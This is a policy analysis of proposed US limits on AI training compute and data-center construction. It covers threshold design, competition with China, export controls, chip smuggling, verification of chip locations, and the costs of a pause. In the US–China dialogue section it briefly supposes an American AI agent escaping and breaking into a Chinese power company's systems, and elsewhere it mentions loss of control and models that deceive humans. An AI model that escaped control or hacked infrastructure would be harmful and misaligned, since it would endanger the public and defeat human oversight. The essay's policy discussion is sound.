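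Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning after the initial training. The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use this method to teach models to reason at length before replying. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much from it as they would have from ten times the initial training compute. Reinforcement learning counts toward a threshold that covers all training, but it uses few operations for the improvement it brings. A model trained with 10^25 operations can therefore do more now than one trained with the same number could when the EU chose that threshold.

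A developer can also use more computing power to run a finished model (inference), either by letting it think for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more inference without further research. A threshold that included inference would depend partly on how people use the model, which a company can't know in advance.

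Developers can also distill a large model into a small one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. During a pause, companies could use distillation to make small copies of the best existing models with little compute. They could not easily use it to surpass those models, because the small model has to learn from a better one.

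The AI researcher Sara Hooker concluded from problems like these in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Fixed thresholds also become too broad as more models cross them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Most of them will be well behind the best models at the time, so officials would spend much of their time on models that add little to the danger.

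Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), call thresholds "one tool among many" and want regulators to combine them with tests of what models can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, calls them a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a threshold covers some harmless models, because regulators can clear them after testing.

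This defense works for laws that use compute to trigger duties, but not for a cap. The Sanders–Casar pause has no further test that could clear a harmless model above the limit, and a dangerous model below it remains legal unless the separate ban on superintelligence and its precursors covers it. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to a cap than to the reporting rules that she and her critics were mostly arguing about.

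A cap could keep up with better methods if officials lowered it regularly. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a highly promising measure. It multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods. But if efficiency improved sixfold each year, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 within 31 months to keep blocking the same capabilities. A hundred H100 chips can perform that many operations in a month, so inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as giant data centers. Officials would also have to choose an efficiency figure from estimates that range from 1 to more than 50.

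### A construction freeze compared with a training cap

A construction freeze would leave much computing power in use. The largest data center operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. If a tenth of this goes to cooling and other overhead, the rest can power about 670,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would perform 10^25 operations in roughly ten hours and almost 7 × 10^26 in a month. A real training run has to proceed in steps and could not use a whole site that efficiently, but a single existing data center could still train models far above the limit in Sanders's other bill.

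The leading companies could also add computing power for a while without new buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The rest ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models. During a freeze, the richest developers could rent chips that these users now use, as Anthropic did when it agreed to take over all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site.

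OpenAI quadrupled its compute every year until 2025. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing when OpenAI and Anthropic together held a fifth of it, and both companies kept up that pace, they would hold four-fifths after one year and could not quadruple again. They would probably hit a limit sooner, since other customers would not give up their chips so easily. Even so, a freeze would affect smaller companies before it affected the developers that most worry its supporters.

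Once the spare compute ran out, a freeze would restrict much more than a cap would. Experiments, training and paying customers would all compete for the same chips, so a company could expand its research only by serving fewer users. Inference would also grow more slowly, which would limit how far companies could strengthen small models by using more compute on each answer.

A cap stops the largest training runs on the day it takes effect, but the supply of compute for everything else keeps growing. It is therefore the better choice for someone worried about a particular giant model in the next year, if the government can detect the training run. Over five years, a freeze looks stronger, unless it lets companies upgrade their chips or build abroad.

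### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Some critics of a pause expect progress to build up during it and then arrive all at once. Suppose training is capped for two years while companies keep building data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, there would be 9 times as much by the end of the pause. If methods also became 6 times as efficient each year, each operation would achieve as much as 36 did before. The first unrestricted models could therefore use about 320 times as much effective compute as the last ones before the pause. On the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), that is a jump of almost 1 point, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

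Without the pause, though, companies would have had the same chips and methods by the same date, and probably better ones, so the pause would not make the eventual model more powerful. But society would lose the intermediate models and the chance to learn from failures like the attack on Hugging Face. People who expect one of those models to cause the catastrophe won't see losing them as a drawback.

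The objection is weaker against a construction freeze, because companies could not add buildings to house more chips while it lasted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even a leap in algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had accumulated the compute. Even if manufacturers stockpiled chips during the freeze, companies would need time afterward to build places to run them, so the gains would arrive gradually.

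Officials could also lift a training cap in stages, for example by raising it tenfold at a time and testing the new models before each further increase. Each stage would add about 0.39 points from compute alone, or about eight months of ordinary progress. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow staged increases through its yearly adjustment of the threshold, but as described it doesn't require them. A pause that expired without a plan for lifting it would carry a much greater risk of a sudden jump in capability than one that had such a plan.

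### What the extra time would be worth

A short delay would be of little use because legislation takes so long. The first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows almost a year just to draft a plan. If a limit delayed dangerous systems by seven months, the government would probably still be drafting its rules when those systems arrived. A two-year delay would be enough to set up a testing program, if Congress acted early and did not treat the delay itself as the solution.

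It is harder to say what safety researchers could achieve. They would have more time to study existing models, and companies would have spare chips for that work. But according to published accounts, the bill would not require companies to use those chips for safety work, and they would earn more by selling more inference. The ban on modifying covered systems could also hinder safety research, since researchers often retrain a model to test whether a safety method works. An exemption for supervised safety research would make the pause more useful at little risk.

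Even with such an exemption, some problems may not show up until models become more capable, so what researchers learn from today's systems may not apply to later ones. The estimates of algorithmic progress don't measure how much an extra year of research would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

The value of the time also depends on the danger. A limit on new frontier models is best suited to preventing loss of control, if the systems that could escape human control are much more capable than today's and need much more compute. It does less against misuse, because existing abilities keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that the best models' capabilities will become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If a current model can already help someone build a biological weapon, a pause on larger models won't stop others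 from reproducing it. Governments would still have to restrict access to such models and to the materials for making weapons.

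## Would limits in one country work if others kept building?

President Trump's main objection to limits on AI is that China would pull ahead. Suppose Congress paused large training runs for two years. Chinese developers would keep training, and within months they might have models as good as the best American ones. American companies could move their largest projects to countries that allowed them. Developers outside Congress's authority would still build dangerous systems, so the pause would do little to prevent a loss of control. The United States would also have weaker AI for defending its networks and less to offer in negotiations over a global rule.

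Supporters of limits reply that rivals would slow down too, because they copy American models and depend on chips that American and allied firms make. Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this reply. The first dangerous system arrives when the fastest developer builds it. Say that American developers lead by L months and pause for T months, and that rivals lose S further months because they have nobody to copy or too few chips. Then:

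delay = the smaller of T and L + S

If a country with a 4-month lead pauses for two years and its rivals don't slow down, the pause delays the danger by 4 months. The rivals would also have to fall 20 months behind schedule for the delay to last the full two years.

### A small lead in models, a large one in chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to L. The true lead may be somewhat longer, since American companies can hold back their best models for months.

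The gap in computing power is much wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in the paper's data and China had 15%. China's real share could be quite different, because the data ended in March 2025 and covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. The paper also counted machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not add to China's share.

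Developers with perhaps a fifth of the leaders' computing power can stay only a few months behind them. MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress suggest that this is because matching an existing model takes less computing power than developing the first of its kind. If American developers stopped, a Chinese company would probably match their last model quickly and then advance more slowly. Nobody has measured how much more slowly, because American developers have never stopped.

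China's access to chips would matter more the longer a limit lasted. If a construction freeze held American computing capacity still while China's tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, China would rise from a fifth of the American level to parity in about 18 months (log 5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.5 years). If a chip shortage held China's growth to 50% a year, parity would take about four years. On these assumptions, China would catch up before the end of a two-year freeze unless export controls limited its supply of chips.

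### Could American developers leave?

A company cannot quickly move a cluster of 100,000 chips, because it would first need a building and over 100 megawatts of power elsewhere. But it could send its next chips abroad, and current export rules would do little to stop it. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule has an exception for certain US-related parties in those countries. It also formally drops a Biden-era control on exporting the parameters of some models, which the administration had already said it would not enforce.

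Congress could deal with most of this by applying a training cap to American companies wherever they train. Their staff, headquarters and many of their customers are in the United States, so American courts could enforce the cap. The moratorium bill's export ban is blunter and would cover nearly every country. A developer could escape a cap on American companies by giving up its American business altogether, but it would still need chips.

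### What export controls have achieved

The controls have worked best in manufacturing. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, so SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes AI processors with older ones. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports industry estimates that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers for the same output. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese firms cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling China's chip industry "probably many years behind". His department helped write the latest restrictions, so he has an interest in their success.

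Washington has been less consistent about the chips themselves. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. That is more than the roughly 670,000 H100s that the largest data center in operation could power, though some of the approved chips may be slower than H100s.

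None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Bessent says that Chinese companies ordered few of them because they want to build their own hardware. The largest loosening of the controls so far may therefore have added little to China's computing power. American policy does not deserve much of the credit, because the Chinese government might have encouraged companies to buy all the chips if it had been in more of a hurry.

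Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries, which the older rules largely allowed. The November rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

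A data center cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips across connected sites, because the rule counts their chips together. Sellers must also find out how the data center checks its customers. If the operator refuses to tell them, the government presumes that the sellers knew about the Chinese customer. A company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, but good enough for experiments and for serving users.

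### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly the government can act on a suspected leak. Federal officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that cut-off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

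An investigation published in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The Justice and Commerce Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, according to *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* in Tom's Hardware.

If the allegation is true, one smuggling operation could supply enough chips for a training run that the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit at home. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2 billion buys 40,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about a week and 10^26 in ten weeks.

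The case became a political scandal on October 29, 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. On the day he returned, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Commerce agents had questioned Alice Huang at the company about 17 months earlier. That interval is several times longer than the lead of American models over their rivals.

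### The chip provisions in the defense bill

The scandal revived several stalled bills. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three of them to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill in early December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

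The original AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees 30 days before approving certain chip export licenses, which Congress could then have blocked by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress could seldom have stopped a sale the president wanted. The newer version restricts sales directly and also covers remote access. Eastland reports that it would block Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. By Eastland's account, Commerce could apparently still license the H200.

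The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China most of the chipmaking machines it can still buy, and would give them eight months before the United States imposed the controls itself. By one estimate, Chinese factories already have at least 340 of the older lithography machines, which the act would not take away.

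Hindustan Times makes a good case that the MATCH Act could backfire. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and those sales help fund the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a ban would send them more customers. The controls would probably increase S for several years and might reduce it later. That trade-off is reasonable for someone who expects dangerous systems by 2030, but less so for someone who expects them in 2045.

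### How inspectors could verify a limit

If China accepted a limit of its own, the United States would not need to rely on shortages, but each government would want proof that the other was complying. Verification would start with a register of AI chips. Chipmakers would give each chip a serial number and report its buyer, and each later owner would report its location. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they left.

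Once chips are registered, inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 1% of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips at random, which would take a few days, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. This method can't detect chips that were never registered, including older stock and anything from an undeclared factory. To find those, a government would have to rely on satellite images, electricity data, informants and spies.

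Checking a chip's location remotely could make some of the visits unnecessary. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip uses a secret key to answer, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 20 milliseconds after the server sent its message comes from at most 2,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is over 2,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that fast cannot be in Shenzhen. The check works only if nobody extracts the key from the chip. It also doesn't stop a Chinese customer from renting a chip in Malaysia and using it remotely.

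Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking processors was untested and perhaps infeasible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are. This makes it hard to keep claiming that location checks are impossible, though customers have not yet had much chance to try to defeat them.

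The hardest thing to verify is what a chip is computing. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training and give them to inspectors with the training data. The inspectors would then rerun a few short stretches of the training and check whether they got the same numbers. This can show that a declared run is genuine, but the inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. The copies would be valuable to a thief or a rival government, so both sides would need a secure place to do the checking.

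### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's governance team put many of these ideas into a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar limit, and would ban further training of existing models if it used more than 10^23 operations. It would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring.

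A single unregistered cluster couldn't break the ban in a reasonable time, because sixteen H100s at 40% utilization need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. They could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 18 days. A group could reach 10^24 in about five weeks by spreading 50 such clusters across 50 offices, if it could train one model over ordinary network connections. That would take 800 chips, a small fraction of what Megaspeed allegedly moved.

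Because any fixed threshold becomes too high as methods improve, the draft also prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is the most doubtful part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips, but research on algorithms may involve only a few people with a whiteboard and a small cluster. To enforce the ban, a government would have to monitor scientists and restrict what they publish, which American courts might not allow. Even without the research ban, the register would cover any university laboratory with three eight-chip servers.

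MIRI's team concedes that advances in AI methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not exist. The other members would also have no easy response if a large member cheated. They could impose sanctions or resume training themselves, but could hardly force a nuclear power to let inspectors in. The agreement would work best as a way for governments to reassure each other when they already want to stop.

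### The US–China dialogue

The two governments are not discussing anything like this. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A channel could still be useful if an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, since Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

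The dialogue has held at least one session, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The report gave November 27 as the date of the next session, but in early December it was still unclear whether that session had taken place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

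The expected agenda for the US-China AI talks in November did not include a limit on computing power. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides could begin by defining a "major risk" and agreeing which incidents they must report and how quickly. Bessent wanted to compare methods for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

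The American and Chinese governments would both have to change course before they could agree on a cap. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In China, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, rejected American executives' calls to slow down and said development comes first, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But he favored restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation. The measures Gao and Gong support are closer to the American bills that impose duties than to a pause.

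Export controls complicate diplomacy with China. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to the November restrictions, and China can restrict minerals that American industry needs, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes. But access to chips is also one of the few things the United States could offer China in exchange for a verified limit. A government that wanted such a deal would have to keep the controls strict enough that China would bargain to have them lifted, and say clearly what it would accept in return.

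### How to tell whether a national limit leaks

Officials would get the earliest warning from chips. A country that has imported 100,000 H100s should have data centers drawing roughly 130 megawatts before cooling. If they draw 40 megawatts, most of the chips are in storage or somewhere else. Officials could also watch the markup Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips. It should fall if the chips become easier to get, but it would also fall if buyers lost interest. American companies' reports of how much computing power they own or rent abroad would show whether they were moving the forbidden training there.

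The models themselves would give later but better evidence. If a foreign developer matched the last unrestricted American model within four to seven months, that alone would not mean the limit had failed, because the developer was already on course to do so. If foreign models then kept improving at the usual pace, even though their developers had nobody left to copy, S would be close to zero and the limit would have gained only as much time as the American lead. If they slowed to half that pace, the limit would be holding back developers whom Congress cannot regulate.

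## What would limits cost, and who would bear the cost?

A limit on compute costs money from the day it takes effect, even if foreign developers ignore it. Investors and construction workers would lose first, and customers would probably pay more for AI. Patients might wait longer for new treatments. Federal officials would gain a great deal of power over what AI companies may build.

### Investment, jobs and prices

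Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. A freeze would destroy less wealth than that, because some of the money pays for foreign sites and Amazon's warehouses, and investors could put the rest to other uses. For example, if a freeze delayed $500 billion of data-center investment by a year, and the money earned 5% elsewhere instead of 12%, the loss would be $35 billion. Half-finished buildings and chips that lose value in storage would add to the loss. If the boom turns out to be a bubble, the delay would save investors money.

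Shareholders would bear much of this loss. *AI Relies on Data Centers*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that almost every American with a retirement account owns part of these companies. People with small accounts would lose little compared with large shareholders.

The industry's figures for jobs and taxes are harder to use. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says that American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. Counts of "supported" jobs usually include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. A moratorium would also leave existing data centers open, so most of these jobs would remain. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that building data centers could create 4.7 million construction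 and skilled-trade jobs. If this is the same figure, Cato has misread it. The coalition itself estimates that a moratorium would eliminate "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, which is a more relevant figure, though it comes from a lobbying group.

Electricians and other building workers would be the first to lose work under a freeze on new data centers. Local governments would lose tax revenue they had hoped for. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato told Reason that Loudoun County in Virginia used its data-center revenue to help cut residents' car tax. A freeze would let Loudoun keep most of that revenue but would prevent a poorer county from following its example.

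Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition also warns, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Most of that rationing would happen through higher prices. If customers wanted 50% more computing than data centers could supply, and each 1% rise in price cut demand by about 1%, the price would have to rise by half. Students and small firms would cut their use more than banks would, while the owners of existing data centers could charge more for the same capacity. A freeze that its sponsors aim at Big Tech could therefore raise Big Tech's profit on every chip it already owns. A cap on training would avoid most of this, because companies could keep adding chips to serve customers.

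### Who pays for the electricity?

Supporters of a freeze reply that the present course also imposes costs on people who never agreed to them. Electricity bills are their most common example. The evidence on bills is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from looking at different years and places.

A power grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer helps pay them. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that between 2015 and 2024, each 10% increase in data-center capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4%. Companies may prefer to build where power is cheap, which would produce a similar pattern even if data centers had no effect on prices. The study therefore uses instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate data-center growth unrelated to local prices. According to the study, supply shortages could reverse the result.

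Household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it since 2019, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026). The review, which Google's charitable arm helped fund, attributes the increases to storm damage, aging equipment, fuel prices and growing demand. Wildfire costs alone add roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, likewise puts data centers "a long way down the list" of causes.

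Data centers are a much bigger cause of rising electricity prices in the region managed by PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy E3, which attributes roughly half of the increase in these capacity costs to growing peak demand, mainly from data centers. PJM partly blamed data centers for a 76% price increase in early 2026, according to Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026). The same article cites the Institute for Energy Research, which compared states and found no statistically significant link between data centers and fast price increases. But such a comparison can miss costs that cross state lines. If a data center in Virginia raises capacity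 prices in New Jersey, where residents had no vote on it, both states' bills go up and the difference between them barely changes.

Some widely quoted figures exaggerate data centers' typical effect on power prices. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report that Sanders's office republished, cites a Bloomberg finding that power costs rose 267% over five years in some regions with many data centers. Rivera Rivota and colleagues estimate that the average national retail price rose 29% between 2019 and 2025.

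Data centers could raise household electricity costs more in the next few years than in the last ten. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, about 41 times the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. In one representative case, supplying them raised household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. If companies could build new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to $9.20 a month. Developers often announce more than they build, so the real increase may well be smaller.

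Zhou and colleagues also found that 68% of the increase came through wholesale electricity prices and 32% through charges for transmission lines. A state that made data centers pay for their own lines would deal with about a third of the increase. To deal with the rest, it would need new power plants to open about as fast as the data centers do.

Several big companies have signed a pledge to protect other customers from these costs, and some states have special tariffs for data centers. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, call this a viable framework but say states still have to turn the promises into binding rules. A freeze would prevent some future price increases but would not lower today's prices. Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, a statement from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation,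 also favors new rules on sharing these costs over a freeze. For safety, Omaar recommends model evaluations and transparency, which are weaker than a freeze because a company can publish its test results and keep training.

### When is a delay worth it?

In its statement on the superintelligence ban, ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks are speculative. The comparison is a little unfair. The tangible benefits come from models that already exist, and the ban concerns future ones, whose benefits are as speculative as their dangers. Still, if better AI would cure diseases, some people will die because it came late. A delay is worth having if

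Δp × V > B

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, V is what the catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefit people give up by waiting. Δp is much smaller than the total risk. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% and expects a pause to remove a hundredth of that risk, Δp is 0.1 percentage points.

The table applies this to a two-year pause and counts both sides in lives. About 8 billion people are alive, and roughly 60 million die each year. The other inputs are invented.

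| | Favorable to a pause | Unfavorable to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of extinction | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Expected lives the pause saves | 8 million | 0.8 million |
| Lives better AI would save per year | 1 million | 6 million |
| Lives lost by waiting two years | 2 million | 12 million |
| Result | Pause | Continue |

Even someone who expects AI to prevent a tenth of all deaths should accept the pause if it lowers the risk by more than 0.15 percentage points (12 million ÷ 8 billion). Anyone who also counts future generations will accept it for a much smaller reduction. But Δp could be close to zero if China or another country built the dangerous system anyway. B also depends on the policy. A cap at 10^25 operations would not affect small specialized biology models, so it would delay less medical research than a freeze that made computing scarce for everyone.

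In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts growth on the scale as well. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people richer by a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones takes $250,000 for a year of life in the United States and $40,000 for consumption, so v is about 6. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption, and society should continue. At 2% the cost is 12%, and it should stop immediately. Jones says openly that he made up these risk figures, and expert estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

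How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the optimal choice in the model is to use AI for 40 years. People would face a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time and, if they survived, would be 55 times richer. With a coefficient of 2, the optimal choice is to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. People would then be 57% richer, and the value of their lives would have risen so much that further gains in wealth would not justify the risk.

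Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. It gives the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, while halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Longer lives and extinction are both matters of survival, so the medical gain doesn't shrink in value as people get richer. ITIF's point about medicine is therefore a much better argument against a ban than its point about family budgets.

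These percentages compare using AI with never using it, so they fit the permanent ban on superintelligence but not a temporary pause, which gives up only the first years of the gains. Jones's equations can also be applied to a two-year wait during which growth and death rates stay as they are. With a coefficient of 2 and a one-time risk of 4%, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 3.8% when AI brings only growth, and below about 2.8% when AI also halves the death rate. So even someone with very high hopes for medicine should wait two years if that lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Nobody knows whether two years of safety research would achieve that.

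Jones notes that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still fall. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, extended his model to pauses. Its author later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

The model also suggests that poor people would object most to limits, because extra income is worth more to them and they would rationally accept more risk for growth than rich people would. If American voters choose a pause, they also choose it for people in much poorer countries who might have preferred to take the risk.

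### Who would decide?

A licensing system tends to favor companies that are already large. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. The Sanders–Casar pause would protect incumbents even before the first license is issued, because they could apparently keep selling models trained with more than 10^25 operations while no newcomer could train one.

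The department might also come to serve the companies it regulates. MeriTalk reports that a board of AI experts would advise it, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would help, but they would exclude some of the people who understand the models best. Officials could also be too cautious, since the public would blame them for allowing a disaster but would never hear about a cure they had delayed.

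Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion column, takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that a cabinet department, whose secretary the president could fire at will, could decide for political reasons which models may proceed. The most serious version of this worry is censorship, which David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has also raised. Because the bill treats the ability to deceive humans as a warning sign, a hostile secretary could call a model's answers about an election deceptive and demand changes before approving it. The company might comply without a written order, which would leave nothing to challenge in court.

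The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* endorses a White House proposal that Congress bar officials from coercing AI companies over content for partisan reasons and let citizens seek redress. Supporters of licensing could adopt both ideas without weakening limits on dangerous capabilities. They could also let the department refuse a license only for listed physical and cyber dangers, and require it to publish its reasons.

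The threat of prison could discourage research that the law permits. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people to study how to detect deception. If the law prohibits "precursor characteristics" without defining them precisely, a university lawyer may advise against such an experiment even if a court would probably allow it. Large companies can afford better legal advice, so more of this work might move to them.

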